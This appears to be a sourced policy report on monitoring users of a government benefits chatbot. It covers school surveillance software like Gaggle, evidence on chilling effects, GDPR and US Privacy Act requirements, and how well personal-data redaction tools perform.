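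Small error rates also add up over a year. In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle flagged nearly 2,200 pupils, about 10% of the district's enrolment, between October 2023 and October 2024. At the district's arts school, about one pupil in four set off an alert. Staff called one of them, Bryn Foster, to the principal's office because she had written a short story with a mildly violent scene. She was glad they were being careful but thought it "a bit much". Some staff don't see such meetings as a cost. A counsellor at another Vancouver school said an alert gave her a chance to get to know a pupil she hadn't met.

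### What a flag can lead to

The Vancouver pupils also lost control of what they had written. When reporters requested records about the monitoring, district staff accidentally sent them links to almost 3,500 documents that had no password and still contained the pupils' names. Bryan and Lurye report that the pupils had written about depression, eating disorders and suicide, and that the files also included poems, essays and role-play with chatbots. At least six pupils were potentially outed to school officials after writing about being gay or transgender or about gender dysphoria.

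Gaggle had saved a screenshot of whatever set off each alert, including false alarms, so the monitoring itself created this collection of the pupils' most sensitive writing. The company has since required a Gaggle login to view the screenshots, except during the first 72 hours. It says emergency contacts need to open the links quickly, often on a phone at night.

Some flags lead to the police. In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee made a joke about killing Mexicans in a chat with classmates, who had been teasing her about her tan. Gaggle's software flagged it, and the police arrested her that morning. Tennessee had just passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence immediately. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and she spent the night in a cell. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Gaggle's chief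 executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school hadn't used the product as intended and that he wished it had treated the joke as "a teachable moment".

Whether this was a false alarm depends on the definition. The violent words were there, but her mother says the context showed they weren't a threat. A team that wants to measure precision has to decide in advance how to classify such cases, or it will be tempted to count every alarming sentence as a success.

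Other flags put pupils in hospital. In Polk County, Florida, a district of more than 100,000 pupils, safety officers reported nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, which led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, or about one for every seven alerts, according to Lurye. Some of those pupils may be alive because they were hospitalised, but the count doesn't show how many of the hospitalisations were overreactions. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that a large number of children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic and damaging.

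### What supporters credit the software with, and how little anyone has tested

School officials in Lawrence say Gaggle detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. One board member, Anne Costello, defended the monitoring as a "trade for the greater good". In Vancouver, an anonymous counsellor who received three or four alerts a month said the district contacted parents immediately in about half the cases. The counsellor said the families often hadn't known anything was wrong. Near Seattle, a middle-school pupil who may have been trafficked used the monitoring to ask for help, writing messages that the pupil knew a staff member would read.

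These accounts are plausible, even though they come from people who chose the software. But they don't show how many of the pupils would have got help anyway from a teacher, a friend or a parent. Bryan and Lurye report that researchers at RAND, a policy institute, looked for studies in 2023 and found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. No independent research shows that such software measurably reduces suicide or violence. Officials in Owasso, Oklahoma, where the schools received close to 1,000 alerts in one year, believe that the software has saved lives but don't measure whether it works.

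Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the RAND report, argues that more alerts won't prevent suicides if a school has too few counsellors to respond. Vancouver's three-year contract cost $328,036, roughly the price of one extra counsellor. A fair test for any monitoring budget, in schools or elsewhere, is whether the same money would help more people if the service spent it on staff they could talk to.

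Most school staff in Durham, North Carolina, found Gaggle helpful in a pilot. But the school board heard that an alert about self-harm had led to a pupil being outed to an unsupportive family, and that another had revealed something a pupil wrote after a teacher promised confidentiality. The board voted to stop using Gaggle in 2023 because it thought the risk of outing pupils and damaging their trust in adults was too high.

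Nine current and former students sued the Lawrence school district in August 2025, alleging "drag-net searches and seizures of all students' protected expression", as quoted in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court*. Student journalists had earlier persuaded administrators to exempt their files, but the plaintiffs allege that the district never honoured the exemption. The district then replaced Gaggle with a similar product, ManagedMethods, without announcing the change. Student journalists who asked for the contracts and emails waited months for a proper response.

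A federal judge ruled that the district had not acted in good faith over those open-records requests, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees to students* (2026), and later set the attorney fees it owed the students at more than $113,000. The court has not yet decided the students' main claim, that the scanning violates their privacy and press freedom. A jury trial is due in January 2027, according to Schneider's *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (2026).

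Schools are an imperfect comparison for a benefits service because their users are children, they own many of the devices, and their staff have a duty to look after pupils that no tax office has towards taxpayers. Adults who ask a government assistant for help have a stronger claim to be left alone, and they have more to lose from a mistaken flag if the department that reads it pays their rent.

### Whether people ask less when they feel watched

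Zoe Reiland, a pupil in Owasso, stopped searching for anything personal, even questions about her period, on her school laptop when she found out about Gaggle. "I was too scared to be curious," she said. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people avoid something lawful because they fear the consequences of being seen. It also weakens the monitoring. The Vancouver counsellor said that students "find a workaround once they know they are getting flagged", so the monitoring may also miss the pupils in trouble.

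One pupil's account can't show how common this is. Most attempts to measure it use Edward Snowden's leaks of June 2013, when newspapers published documents revealing mass internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA), including a programme called PRISM. If surveillance deters people, they should have started avoiding suspicious topics then.

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, tested this on Wikipedia. The study covers 48 articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, matched to a list of terrorism-related keywords from the Department of Homeland Security, and counts their views each month from January 2012 to August 2014. Penney fitted a line to the months before the revelations and another to the months after, using the equation:

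views = β₀ + β₁·time + β₂·intervention + β₃·postslope + error

β₀ is the starting level and β₁ is the monthly growth before June 2013. β₂ measures any sudden jump or drop at that point, and β₃ measures any change in the growth afterwards. This design, an interrupted time series, is better than comparing two averages because it allows for a trend that was already under way.

Views of the 48 Wikipedia articles in Penney's study immediately dropped by more than 30%. Without the article on Hamas, whose readership rose sharply during two wars in Gaza, the drop was just under 25%. Excluding that article, views had been growing by about 41,000 a month and then began falling by about 26,000 a month. Views of English Wikipedia as a whole also fell by 15% in June 2013. Subtracting that leaves a drop of about 10 percentage points that Penney could attribute to the revelations.

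The evidence is weaker when the terrorism articles are compared with similar ones. Penney compared the 30 terrorism articles that raised the most privacy concerns in a survey with 23 articles about domestic security agencies, which readers had less reason to fear opening. Views of the terrorism articles fell by about 26% and views of the security articles by about 19%, a gap of only seven points. The drop for the security articles was statistically significant in the basic model (p = 0.010), but became a small, insignificant rise (p = 0.508) when Penney corrected for the similarity between consecutive months' figures. The drop for the terrorism articles remained after the same correction, and views of a group of infrastructure articles showed no sudden drop. There was probably some effect, but its estimated size depends heavily on the model and comparison group.

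The results of the survey behind the article ratings are also less dramatic than the page views. Respondents rated how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring them, on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The average was 2.62, slightly below the midpoint.

Another weakness in the data is that Penney's study counted only desktop views, at a time when readers were moving to phones (The Signpost, *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers*, 2017). Such statistics missed about a third of all views (The ed17 and Tony1, *Wikipedia's traffic statistics understated by nearly one-third*, 2014). A gradual move to phones can't easily explain a sudden drop in one month, but it could explain some of the decline over the following year. Penney contrasts that decline with the continued growth of Wikipedia as a whole, but the site-wide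 figures include phones.

The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have raised interest in terrorism just before the revelations, in which case views would probably have fallen by June even without them. Penney acknowledges that the data don't show which countries the readers were in, or whether they read about the same subjects elsewhere instead.

The study became evidence in a lawsuit that Wikipedia's parent foundation brought against the NSA. In *Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, Penney (2018) told the court that awareness of the surveillance was "highly likely to have had a large-scale chilling effect" on Wikipedia's users. The *Salzberg Declaration* is a statistician's assessment of the methods and conclusions, made at the Justice Department's request. Penney (2019) called that analysis flawed in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney*.

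Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a smaller effect in Google searches. They used Google Trends, which reports the relative popularity of search terms, to compare searches before and after June 2013, including searches for terms that might interest the US government. Penney's 2016 article puts the fall in privacy-sensitive searches at 5%, and the 2018 declaration at 4%. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called the change in the United States "small but definite", and said it was a wild exaggeration to report that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words.

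For a benefits service, the kinds of searches that fell matter more than the average fall. According to Priceonomics, Americans did not cut back on personally sensitive searches, such as those about gender reassignment, although people in other countries did. Questions about illness, debt or a failed relationship are more like those searches than like searches about bombs. But people using a benefits assistant are writing directly to the government, unlike Americans searching Google in 2013.

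Marthews and Tucker (2017), in *The impact of online surveillance on behavior*, argue that such studies settle whether surveillance has a chilling effect and allow the debate to move on to what to do about it. They seem right that some effect exists, but they are too confident about its size, which a team needs to know to compare the loss with the threats that monitoring would catch.

### Experiments, surveys and chatbots

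An experiment avoids some of these problems because the researcher decides who sees the warning. In a 2016 study by Elizabeth Stoycheff, which Penney's declaration summarises, some participants read terms of use reminding them that their online activity could be monitored. The reminder made people less willing to express political views, especially if they thought their views were unpopular. This is better evidence of cause and effect than a change in page views, but people lose little by keeping an opinion off Facebook, whereas someone who needs a benefit has a strong reason to ask how to claim it even if the conversation is monitored.

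Surveys produce much larger numbers. In Penney's survey of more than 1,200 American internet users, 78% said that possible government surveillance would make them more careful about what they searched for. The Pew Research Center asked about past behaviour and found that 34% of those who knew about the surveillance programmes had taken at least one step to hide information from the government. These steps could be as minor as changing a privacy setting. Penney acknowledges that what people say about privacy often differs from what they do, so the 78% figure is a poor guide to how many questions people would stop asking a service.

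Research on chatbots has begun to record similar fears. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) reports interviews with women who used chatbots for information about sexual and reproductive health. Nine participants worried about government access to their conversations, including ones about abortion. Some thought that certain words, combined with a user's location, could get a conversation flagged as criminal. Others expected the companies to treat abortion conversations like any other, or with more care. The interviews can't show how many women avoid chatbots, because every participant already used one.

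None of these studies measures whether monitoring leads people to ask a government assistant fewer questions, but even a small effect would matter. If monitoring deterred people from asking 1% of the 1,000,000 monthly questions in the invented example, 10,000 would go unasked each month, twice the number of false alarms. A 4% fall, like the one in the Google study, would mean 40,000 unasked questions. Some people would phone a helpline or read the guidance instead, but others might miss a payment they were entitled to.

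A service can learn more about its own users without reading anything they write. GOV.UK Chat already shows new users a screen about how it uses their conversations, so its operators could count how many people leave at that point. Some will leave for reasons unrelated to privacy, such as boredom. To account for them, a service could randomly show each new user either a brief notice or one that describes the monitoring in detail, both accurate, and compare how many in each group go on to ask a question.

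This comparison would measure the effect of the wording, not the effect of the monitoring as a whole. Someone who already assumes that the government reads everything will be equally cautious with either notice, and people who never open the app won't be counted. To reach them, the service would have to ask people who use its helplines and offices why they didn't try the assistant.

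## Checking the plan against privacy law

Estimates of false alarms and unasked questions also matter legally. In Europe and the UK, a public body must show that reading what people type is necessary and that the benefits justify the intrusion. This is hard to do without knowing roughly how many harmless people the monitoring will affect. US federal law sets fewer such limits, and people's rights can depend on how staff look up a record.

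The main European privacy law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Britain kept its own version when it left the EU, and amended it with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under either version, a team that plans to monitor an assistant has to establish its legal basis, whether it will handle special category data, and exactly what the monitoring is for. It then has to show that the monitoring is necessary and proportionate, usually in a written impact assessment. A plan can fail on any of these points, so one with a valid legal basis can still fail because it keeps logs that nobody needs.

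### Why consent is a doubtful legal basis

Article 6 of the GDPR lists the legal bases, or permitted grounds, for using personal data. A government service will usually choose between consent and public task. Public task applies when the body needs the data for a task in the public interest or for its official functions, and the law provides for that task. Companies often rely on their legitimate interests instead, but Article 6 bars public authorities from doing so for their official tasks. The same bar applies to the British ground that the 2025 Act created for "recognised" legitimate interests, such as detecting crime and protecting vulnerable people, even though that ground seems well suited to safety monitoring.

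Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. According to the GDPR's preamble, consent given to a public authority is unlikely to be free, because the authority has so much more power than the person. Someone who needs help with the rent, for example, has little power to negotiate with the department that pays it. Consent can still work where people lose little by refusing. In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, gives the example of a town that emails residents about roadworks if they sign up.

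In the October 2025 privacy notice, the Government Digital Service (GDS) relied on consent for people who use GOV.UK Chat. The best argument for this is that Chat is optional, like the roadworks emails. People opt in, according to *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, and they have other ways to get the same guidance.

Consent is a poor legal basis for the monitoring. The notice lists several uses of the data, including keeping a chat history, analysing how people use the service and investigating "dangerous or malicious use". It offers no way to accept the history and refuse the rest. It is also odd to say people gave informed consent to the analysis of their personal data when the Government Digital Service terms tell them not to enter any.

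Withdrawal causes a bigger problem, because someone who tries to jailbreak the assistant could withdraw consent the next day and ask GDS to delete the evidence. GDS might be able to refuse, for example if it needed the conversation for a legal claim, but it would be relying on an exception. Under the Board's guidelines, an organisation can't simply switch to another legal basis when consent becomes inconvenient. Users also can't consent for other people. For example, a woman asking about a carer's benefit may describe her father's dementia without his consent.

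Other government services avoid these problems by relying on public task as their legal basis. The *Privacy policy AI assistant trial* uses it for an assistant on business.gov.uk, and its stated purposes include spotting security threats. The Government Digital Service (GDS) also relies on public task when its helpdesk answers enquiries. With this basis, GDS would have to show that it needs the data for each purpose, and users would gain a right to object. Relying on public task would also be less misleading than a consent screen, which suggests that people can refuse the monitoring and still use the service.

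The October notice was still online on 28 May 2026, two weeks after the official launch. GDS has since changed some of the wording and may have changed the legal basis too. Asking people to opt in doesn't establish which legal basis applies, because a service can do that and still rely on public task.

The notice also seems to contain a slip about people whose personal data appears on GOV.UK pages. It gives public task as the legal basis but cites Article 6(1)(f), which covers legitimate interests, instead of Article 6(1)(e). The GOV.UK website's own *Privacy notice* relies on legitimate interests for site security. That is lawful only if protecting the site falls outside the department's official tasks.

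### Sensitive details

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of special category data unless a listed condition applies. For a government assistant, the realistic conditions are explicit consent, which has the weaknesses just described, and substantial public interest, which needs a basis in law. British departments usually rely on a condition in the Data Protection Act 2018 for "statutory and government purposes". They must also keep a policy document explaining how they comply and when they delete the data.

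GDS takes a strict view of special category data elsewhere in the same app. Users can pick topics for the home screen, and the *GOV.UK app privacy notice* acknowledges that picking "Health and disability" may disclose special category data. GDS therefore names the government-purposes condition, even though the choice stays on the user's phone and GDS can't see it. The October notice for Chat names the same condition for data on GOV.UK pages, but it names none for users' questions, even though GDS stores and can read them and a user might type that they have epilepsy.

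GDS tells users that it will process any personal data its filter misses, including details of illnesses, even though its terms forbid entering it. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in 2022 that information counts as special category data even if it reveals something sensitive only indirectly. British courts don't have to follow that ruling, but a team would be wise to assume that any log from a benefits assistant contains health data.

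Monitoring can also create sensitive data. UK law treats allegations of crime as criminal offence data, which has its own restrictions under Article 10. If software labels a conversation "possible fraud" and the label can be traced to an account, the department may have to justify the label separately from the words that prompted it.

### A purpose narrow enough to test

The GDPR requires a specified and explicit purpose for collecting personal data. According to the October notice, GDS needs the data to "provide, secure and improve" Chat, which would cover almost anything a team might want to do with a conversation. "Detect, prevent and investigate dangerous or malicious use" is more specific, but "dangerous" could describe a jailbreak, a threat against a jobcentre or a message from someone who is suicidal, and each needs different data and a different response.

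A useful check is whether a manager could use the stated purpose to turn down a request. If the purpose is "to find attempts to make the assistant break its rules, so that developers can block them", a manager could refuse an analyst who wanted to count users with mental illnesses. A purpose such as "to keep the service safe" probably wouldn't give the manager grounds to refuse. Writing the purposes separately also makes the next step possible, because whether a log is necessary depends on what it is for.

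### Is the inspection necessary?

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle data, published a toolkit on necessity in 2017. It is for people who draft EU laws, but its steps suit a government service well:

1. Describe the measure in factual detail.
2. Identify which rights it limits, and whose.
3. Define the objective, with evidence that the problem exists.
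4. Choose the least intrusive option that would still be effective.

Storing every GOV.UK Chat conversation, linked to an account code, so that staff can check the quality of answers affects every user and everyone whom users mention. Quality checks matter because a wrong answer about benefits can cost someone money. But storing every conversation is hard to justify at the fourth step. GDS scored only a small sample of answers in the web pilot, which suggests that a sample is enough, and staff can score an answer without knowing which account received it.

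GDS can reasonably respond that it keeps usage data for a year partly to find problems that its own testing has missed. This justifies keeping some real conversations. To justify keeping all of them, GDS would need to show that a sample with the account codes removed would miss important faults. GDS also has a separate reason to store conversations, which is to show users their chat history. That reason no longer applies once a user clears the history, but GDS still keeps the server copy.

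An automatic check for jailbreaks is easier to justify under privacy law because it has to inspect every question to work, but storing the harmless questions afterwards needs a separate justification.

### Is it proportionate?

Inspection can be necessary and still do more harm than good. Under the EDPS's 2019 guidelines on proportionality, the team first assesses how important the aim is and how far the measure would achieve it. The team then works out how many people the measure affects and how deeply it intrudes on them, and weighs this intrusion against the expected benefit. If the intrusion is too great, the team has to add safeguards or drop the measure.

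In the invented example described earlier, adding a second automatic check to the detector meant that staff opened about 4,900 fewer harmless questions a month but missed about two more dangerous ones. If "dangerous" means a jailbreak on an assistant that can't reach anyone's files, missing two more attacks hardly matters, and opening the extra questions would be very hard to defend. If it means a threat to kill, a department might defend opening them, but only if somebody could act on the flags in time. The lack of evidence that school monitoring reduces suicide or violence would count heavily against a similar system here, because a measure that doesn't work can't justify any intrusion.

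### What the surveillance cases add

Europe's courts have applied these ideas mostly to phone and internet surveillance. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice of the EU struck down a directive that made companies store records of everyone's communications for six months to two years. The records showed who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. The court objected that the directive covered people with no link to serious crime, set no objective limits on officials' access and didn't require a court or independent body to approve it.

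In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the same court ruled that governments can't order such general storage of traffic and location data even to fight serious crime. They may order it for a limited time if they face a genuine, serious threat to national security. The court set similar conditions for automatic analysis of everyone's data. Because such analysis makes mistakes, it also required a person to re-examine each positive result before the authorities take action against anyone. In a second case of the same name in 2024, the court accepted general storage of internet addresses to fight ordinary crime, as long as companies keep them strictly separate from other data that would reveal people's private lives.

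In *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that an intelligence agency may intercept communications in bulk but found that the British system violated the right to private life. No independent body authorised the interception, warrant applications didn't describe the categories of search terms, and analysts didn't need prior internal approval to search for terms linked to a particular person. The court also held that the intrusion grows as communications are collected, then searched automatically, then read by an analyst. The court is not an EU court, and its judgments still bind Britain.

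A government's log of its own assistant differs from all of these. The government is a party to the conversation, so it isn't intercepting anything, and it can tell users about the monitoring beforehand. The log also covers only what people chose to ask, while phone records can trace almost everything a person does in a day. But a chat log includes the content of the conversation. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, the court found that the directive left the essence of the right to privacy intact partly because it didn't give officials the content of communications.

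| Point from the cases | How it applies to a government's own chat log |
|---|---|
| Storing private information is an intrusion even if nobody reads it | Carries over, so an encrypted, unread log still needs a justification |
| Governments can't order companies to store everyone's records to fight crime | Doesn't apply directly, but "the police may want it one day" would be a weak reason to keep a log |
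| Access needs objective limits | Carries over |
| A court or independent body must approve access | Unrealistic for routine quality checks, but sensible before staff search for a named person on behalf of the police |
| A person must re-examine automatic results | Carries over to any flag that could lead to action against a user |
| Strict separation can make storage less intrusive | Carries over, for example by keeping account codes apart from the text |

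These judgments are more useful as a guide to the safeguards a court would expect than as a test of whether a department may log chatbot conversations. None of them decides that question, so citing them as a ban would overstate what they held.

### What an impact assessment must contain

Article 35 of the GDPR requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people, and it specifically includes large-scale use of special category data. A public benefits assistant that stores conversations will almost certainly qualify. The assessment has to include at least:

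- a systematic description of the processing and its purposes;
- an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate;
- an assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms;
- the measures that will reduce those risks.

For a monitored assistant, the description should list every place that stores a copy of a user's question, including analytics systems and error records. The risks should cover the expected number of false alarms, what happens to people staff wrongly suspect, and the possibility that some people may stop asking questions. The organisation has to consult its data protection officer and, where appropriate, seek the views of the people affected. If a high risk remains despite the safeguards, it has to consult the regulator before it starts.

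The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), wrote its *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) template* for its own staff. In it, the ICO instructs them to begin the assessment at the start of a project and return to it throughout, and warns that the result may mean they can't continue the project.

The ICO investigated Snap over its poor assessment of My AI, a chatbot it launched inside Snapchat in February 2023. Anthony Collins' *Investigation into chatbot a warning shot for industry* explains that Snap produced four versions of the assessment that year, but they contained only a cursory, high-level account of the risks in a table. The ICO closed the case in 2024, after Snap had written a fuller assessment. A department that fills in a template with "risk: low, mitigation: training" could expect similar criticism.

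The Government Digital Service (GDS) completed its assessment of Chat in September 2025, when it planned only a small test. By May 2026, Chat was open to all the app's registered users, more than half a million people. The GDPR requires organisations to review an assessment when the risk changes, and such a large increase in scale clearly counts. GDS may have reviewed its assessment, but its public record still lists only the September version.

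### EU rules on keeping logs, and what changed in 2026

Some laws require records that privacy law would otherwise discourage. Public-records laws do this, and so does the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and check how it operates. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

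The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or reclaim those benefits. This covers an assistant that scores claims, but probably not one that explains published guidance. An assistant that collects someone's circumstances and tells them they don't qualify is harder to classify, especially if the person then gives up on claiming.

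The logging duty requires a record of events, which need not include the full text of a conversation. For an assistant that fills in forms, the record of actions described earlier would give an investigator much of what they need. But if a system judges eligibility from what people type, nobody could explain a decision without the text. Even then, a department couldn't use the logging duty to justify keeping every conversation, because the AI Act leaves the GDPR in force.

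These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*), took effect on 27 July, and the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, gives the same start date for the listed uses, which include benefits (*Digital Omnibus on artificial intelligence*).

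The European Commission also proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, but the EU has not adopted them. One would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that information wouldn't always count as personal just because someone could identify the person it described. A contractor analysing coded chat logs without access to the accounts behind the codes might then have argued that the GDPR didn't apply to its work.

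The member states rejected that change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their negotiating position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the states kept the existing definition and added standards for pseudonymisation, which means replacing identifying details with codes. The European Parliament had not yet agreed on its own position, so final negotiations couldn't begin.

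Impact assessments may also change. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* describes plans to streamline them. In spring 2026, Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reported a draft under which the European Data Protection Board would list situations in which processing is unlikely to be high-risk. A team designing a benefits assistant now should plan for the existing rules. A service that stores health questions would probably never appear on such a list.

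### The United States: how staff find a record

The Privacy Act of 1974 gives people rights over federal records about them, but most of those rights depend on whether the agency has a "system of records", meaning a group of records from which it retrieves information by a person's name or by a number or other identifier assigned to them. An agency with such a system must publish a system of records notice, keep only relevant and necessary information, limit disclosure, and let people see and correct their records, although it can claim exemptions. The Act protects only US citizens and permanent residents, so a foreigner asking about a first visa generally has no rights under it.

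In *Henke v. Department of Commerce* (1996), the federal appeals court in Washington held that an agency has a system of records only if it actually searches the records by name, not just if it could. But the court added that even a few searches by name might be enough if the agency compiled the information mainly to investigate people, which could easily be true of a safety log.

GSA (2026) concluded in its June assessment of USAi, the assistant for federal employees, that no system of records notice applies because personal information is "not regularly retrieved by personal identifier". The same assessment lists reports that administrators can produce on individuals, including access records, usage levels and troubleshooting logs tied to specific users. Users can also open their own chat history, which the system presumably finds through their account.

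GSA's conclusion is easier to defend for members of the public whose details employees paste into USAi. If nobody searches USAi for a claimant's name, then under *Henke* it probably isn't a system of records for that claimant. The conclusion looks doubtful for employees, because the word "regularly" isn't in the statute and an administrator who produces a report on one user is retrieving information by an identifier.

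Claimants lose the most from this conclusion. GSA offers no procedure for correcting information because, it says, the system doesn't maintain records about individuals. People can view only what they typed into the system themselves, so a claimant can't view a letter that a caseworker pasted into USAi. GSA also answered "Not Applicable" to the question on its own form about its legal authority to collect the information, on the grounds that collecting personal information isn't the system's purpose. The GDPR requires a body to have a legal basis for handling any personal data, including data it receives by accident.

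The US Treasury answered the retrieval question differently in its *Privacy and Civil Liberties Impact Assessment for the Treasury ChatGPT Enterprise* (2026). It accepted that it retrieves records by identifier and applied an existing notice to its account records. For personal details in prompts, it relies on the notices for the systems those details came from. The Treasury also forwards prompts and conversations to its security centre, so acknowledging a system of records hasn't stopped it from monitoring closely.

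The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, also uses USAi. FHFA's *Privacy Impact Assessment (PIA) USAi* (2026) reports that neither FHFA nor GSA searches the platform by personal identifier. Yet the system records users' prompts, locations and clicks, and FHFA may use this information to "monitor for appropriate use". To check whether one employee had misused the tool, a manager would probably have to look up that employee.

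The test gives strange results for a public assistant. If a US agency ran a service like GOV.UK Chat, which uses a code to find each person's earlier conversations, it would probably have a system of records. An agency that kept sessions anonymous and had staff read 5,000 flagged conversations a month might not, as long as nobody searched by name. The test gives agencies a useful reason not to build files on individuals, but it doesn't limit how many strangers' conversations staff may read. America.gov could also go from having no system of records to having one when it connects to Login.gov.

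The Privacy Act also generally forbids agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, such as through political speech, unless a statute or the person authorises it or the record falls within an authorised law enforcement activity. In *Albright v. United States* (1980), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., applied this rule to a record outside any system of records. An agency that labels and stores users' political questions could therefore break the law even if it never searches those records by name.

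### American impact assessments and White House rules

Section 208 of the E-Government Act of 2002 requires a privacy impact assessment before an agency develops or buys technology that handles identifiable information about the public, however the agency retrieves that information. The assessment must cover what the agency collects and why, how it will use and share the information, what notice or choice people get, how it protects the data, and whether it is creating a system of records. GSA's template for USAi also includes questions on data quality, training and auditing.

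These assessments are useful to outsiders, who can see the contradictions in the USAi paperwork only because agencies published it. But they are a weaker check than European ones on whether monitoring should happen at all. Section 208 doesn't require an agency to show that the benefits outweigh the intrusion, and no independent regulator has to approve a risky plan. The section is also hard to enforce in court. In 2017 and 2019, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected attempts by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, to enforce it because the group had not shown that the missing assessments harmed it or its members.

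The White House Office of Management and Budget set separate rules for agencies' use of AI in memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. The strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people. Agencies have to test such systems before using them, write an impact assessment that covers privacy, and monitor the systems for as long as they run. Agencies had a year to adopt these practices.

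An assistant that helps decide claims will usually count as high-impact, while one that only explains guidance often won't. The memorandum requires agencies to monitor high-impact assistants, but it doesn't require staff to read everyone's conversations. An agency could meet much of this requirement with test questions, error totals and a record of the system's actions.

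## Removing personal details before a question is stored

A department that needs to keep some real conversations can make this less intrusive by first removing personal details, a step called redaction. Its value depends partly on where it happens, because anything that handles a question before redaction has access to the original.

A filter can run on the user's own device, at the point where questions enter the service, or inside sealed hardware, meaning servers designed so that even the company running them can't see the data inside.

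| Where the filter sits | What goes in | What comes out | Whom users must trust | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's device | The question as typed | The question without the details the filter removed | Whoever writes and updates the app | A small model misses details, or an update changes what the filter does |
| Service entrance, before storage | The question as typed | A redacted question or a rejection | The operator, its staff and its cloud supplier | Details get through to the log, or an error record keeps the original |
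| Sealed hardware | An encrypted question that only the sealed server can open | An answer, plus any records the design allows | The chip makers and the people who check the software | Someone with physical access extracts the keys, or the software releases too much |

### What a pattern check misses

GOV.UK Chat checks each question for phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers when the user submits it, and rejects the whole question if it finds one. This is cruder than masking the number and processing the rest, but it is predictable, needs few resources and lets users decide how to rephrase the question.

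The filter that the Government Digital Service describes can also reject questions that reveal nothing about the user. If someone pastes in the sender's address from a suspicious email and asks whether the email came from the tax authority, the filter would turn the question away, even though the address belongs to a fraudster.

Someone who works in Aldmoor, an imaginary town of 2,000 people, might ask, "My visa ran out in May while I was in hospital having chemotherapy. I work for the vet in Aldmoor. Can I go back to work?" The question contains no digits and no @ sign, so it passes the filter. The log would show that the writer has probably had cancer, may have no right to be in the country, and works for the Aldmoor vet. If the vet has eight staff and only one needs a visa, a neighbour or an immigration official could identify the writer.

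More patterns would help detect National Insurance numbers, which have a fixed format. A list of medical words would catch "chemotherapy", but a service that rejected every question mentioning an illness would be useless to people asking about disability benefits.

### Redaction by language models

A language model can use context to tell that "May" is a month in the question from Aldmoor and a surname in "Mrs May is my landlady". The model marks the personal details, and the software replaces them with labels. A light redaction might produce "My visa ran out in MONTH while I was in hospital having chemotherapy. I work for the vet in TOWN." The redacted question still mentions the illness, but the writer is harder to identify, and a reviewer can still judge whether the service gave the right answer.

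A heavier redaction might produce "My DOCUMENT ran out in MONTH while I was HEALTH. I work for EMPLOYER. Can I go back to work?" The document could now be a driving licence, so the reviewer can't tell whether the answer was right. The redaction needn't affect the user's answer if the service works from the full text, held briefly in memory, and stores only the redacted version. GOV.UK Chat stores each question before a model reads it, so it would have to change the order of its steps to do this.

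Small models can miss very little personal data in tests. *A Comparative Study of Light-weight Language Models for PII Masking* (2025) measured the share of personal-data tokens (words or pieces of words) that each model failed to mask. A version of the Mistral model trained for the task missed 0.98%, and the best version of an older model, T5, missed 1.15%. Another version of Mistral missed 0.92% but masked more harmless text. The earlier T5 baseline, from *PRvL* (2025), missed 2.4% on artificial text with the personal details already labelled. Real users' misspelled, rambling questions are likely to be harder to mask.

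A filter that misses only 1% of personal details still leaves a lot of them in a large log. If it misses details at random and each question contains four, about 4% of questions will keep at least one. The hypothetical service that receives 1,000,000 questions a month would store roughly 39,000 such questions each month.

Results are much worse on realistic documents. Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *RedactionBench*, tested 35 models on 200 documents, most of them based on real ones such as government forms. A typical document had 108 labelled passages, compared with three to seven per sample in the artificial datasets that developers commonly use. The score works roughly like this:

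score = mandatory details removed / (all mandatory details + penalties for wrong removals)

The strongest general-purpose models averaged 0.71, the best small specialised models reached 0.58, and the best small language model reached 0.45. These scores count both missed details and harmless passages wrongly removed. A model would score 0.71 if it removed only 71% of the mandatory details and nothing else, or if it removed all of them along with four harmless passages for every ten details. A department choosing a redaction tool should ask for the two kinds of error separately, because a miss exposes someone, while a wrong removal only makes the log less useful.

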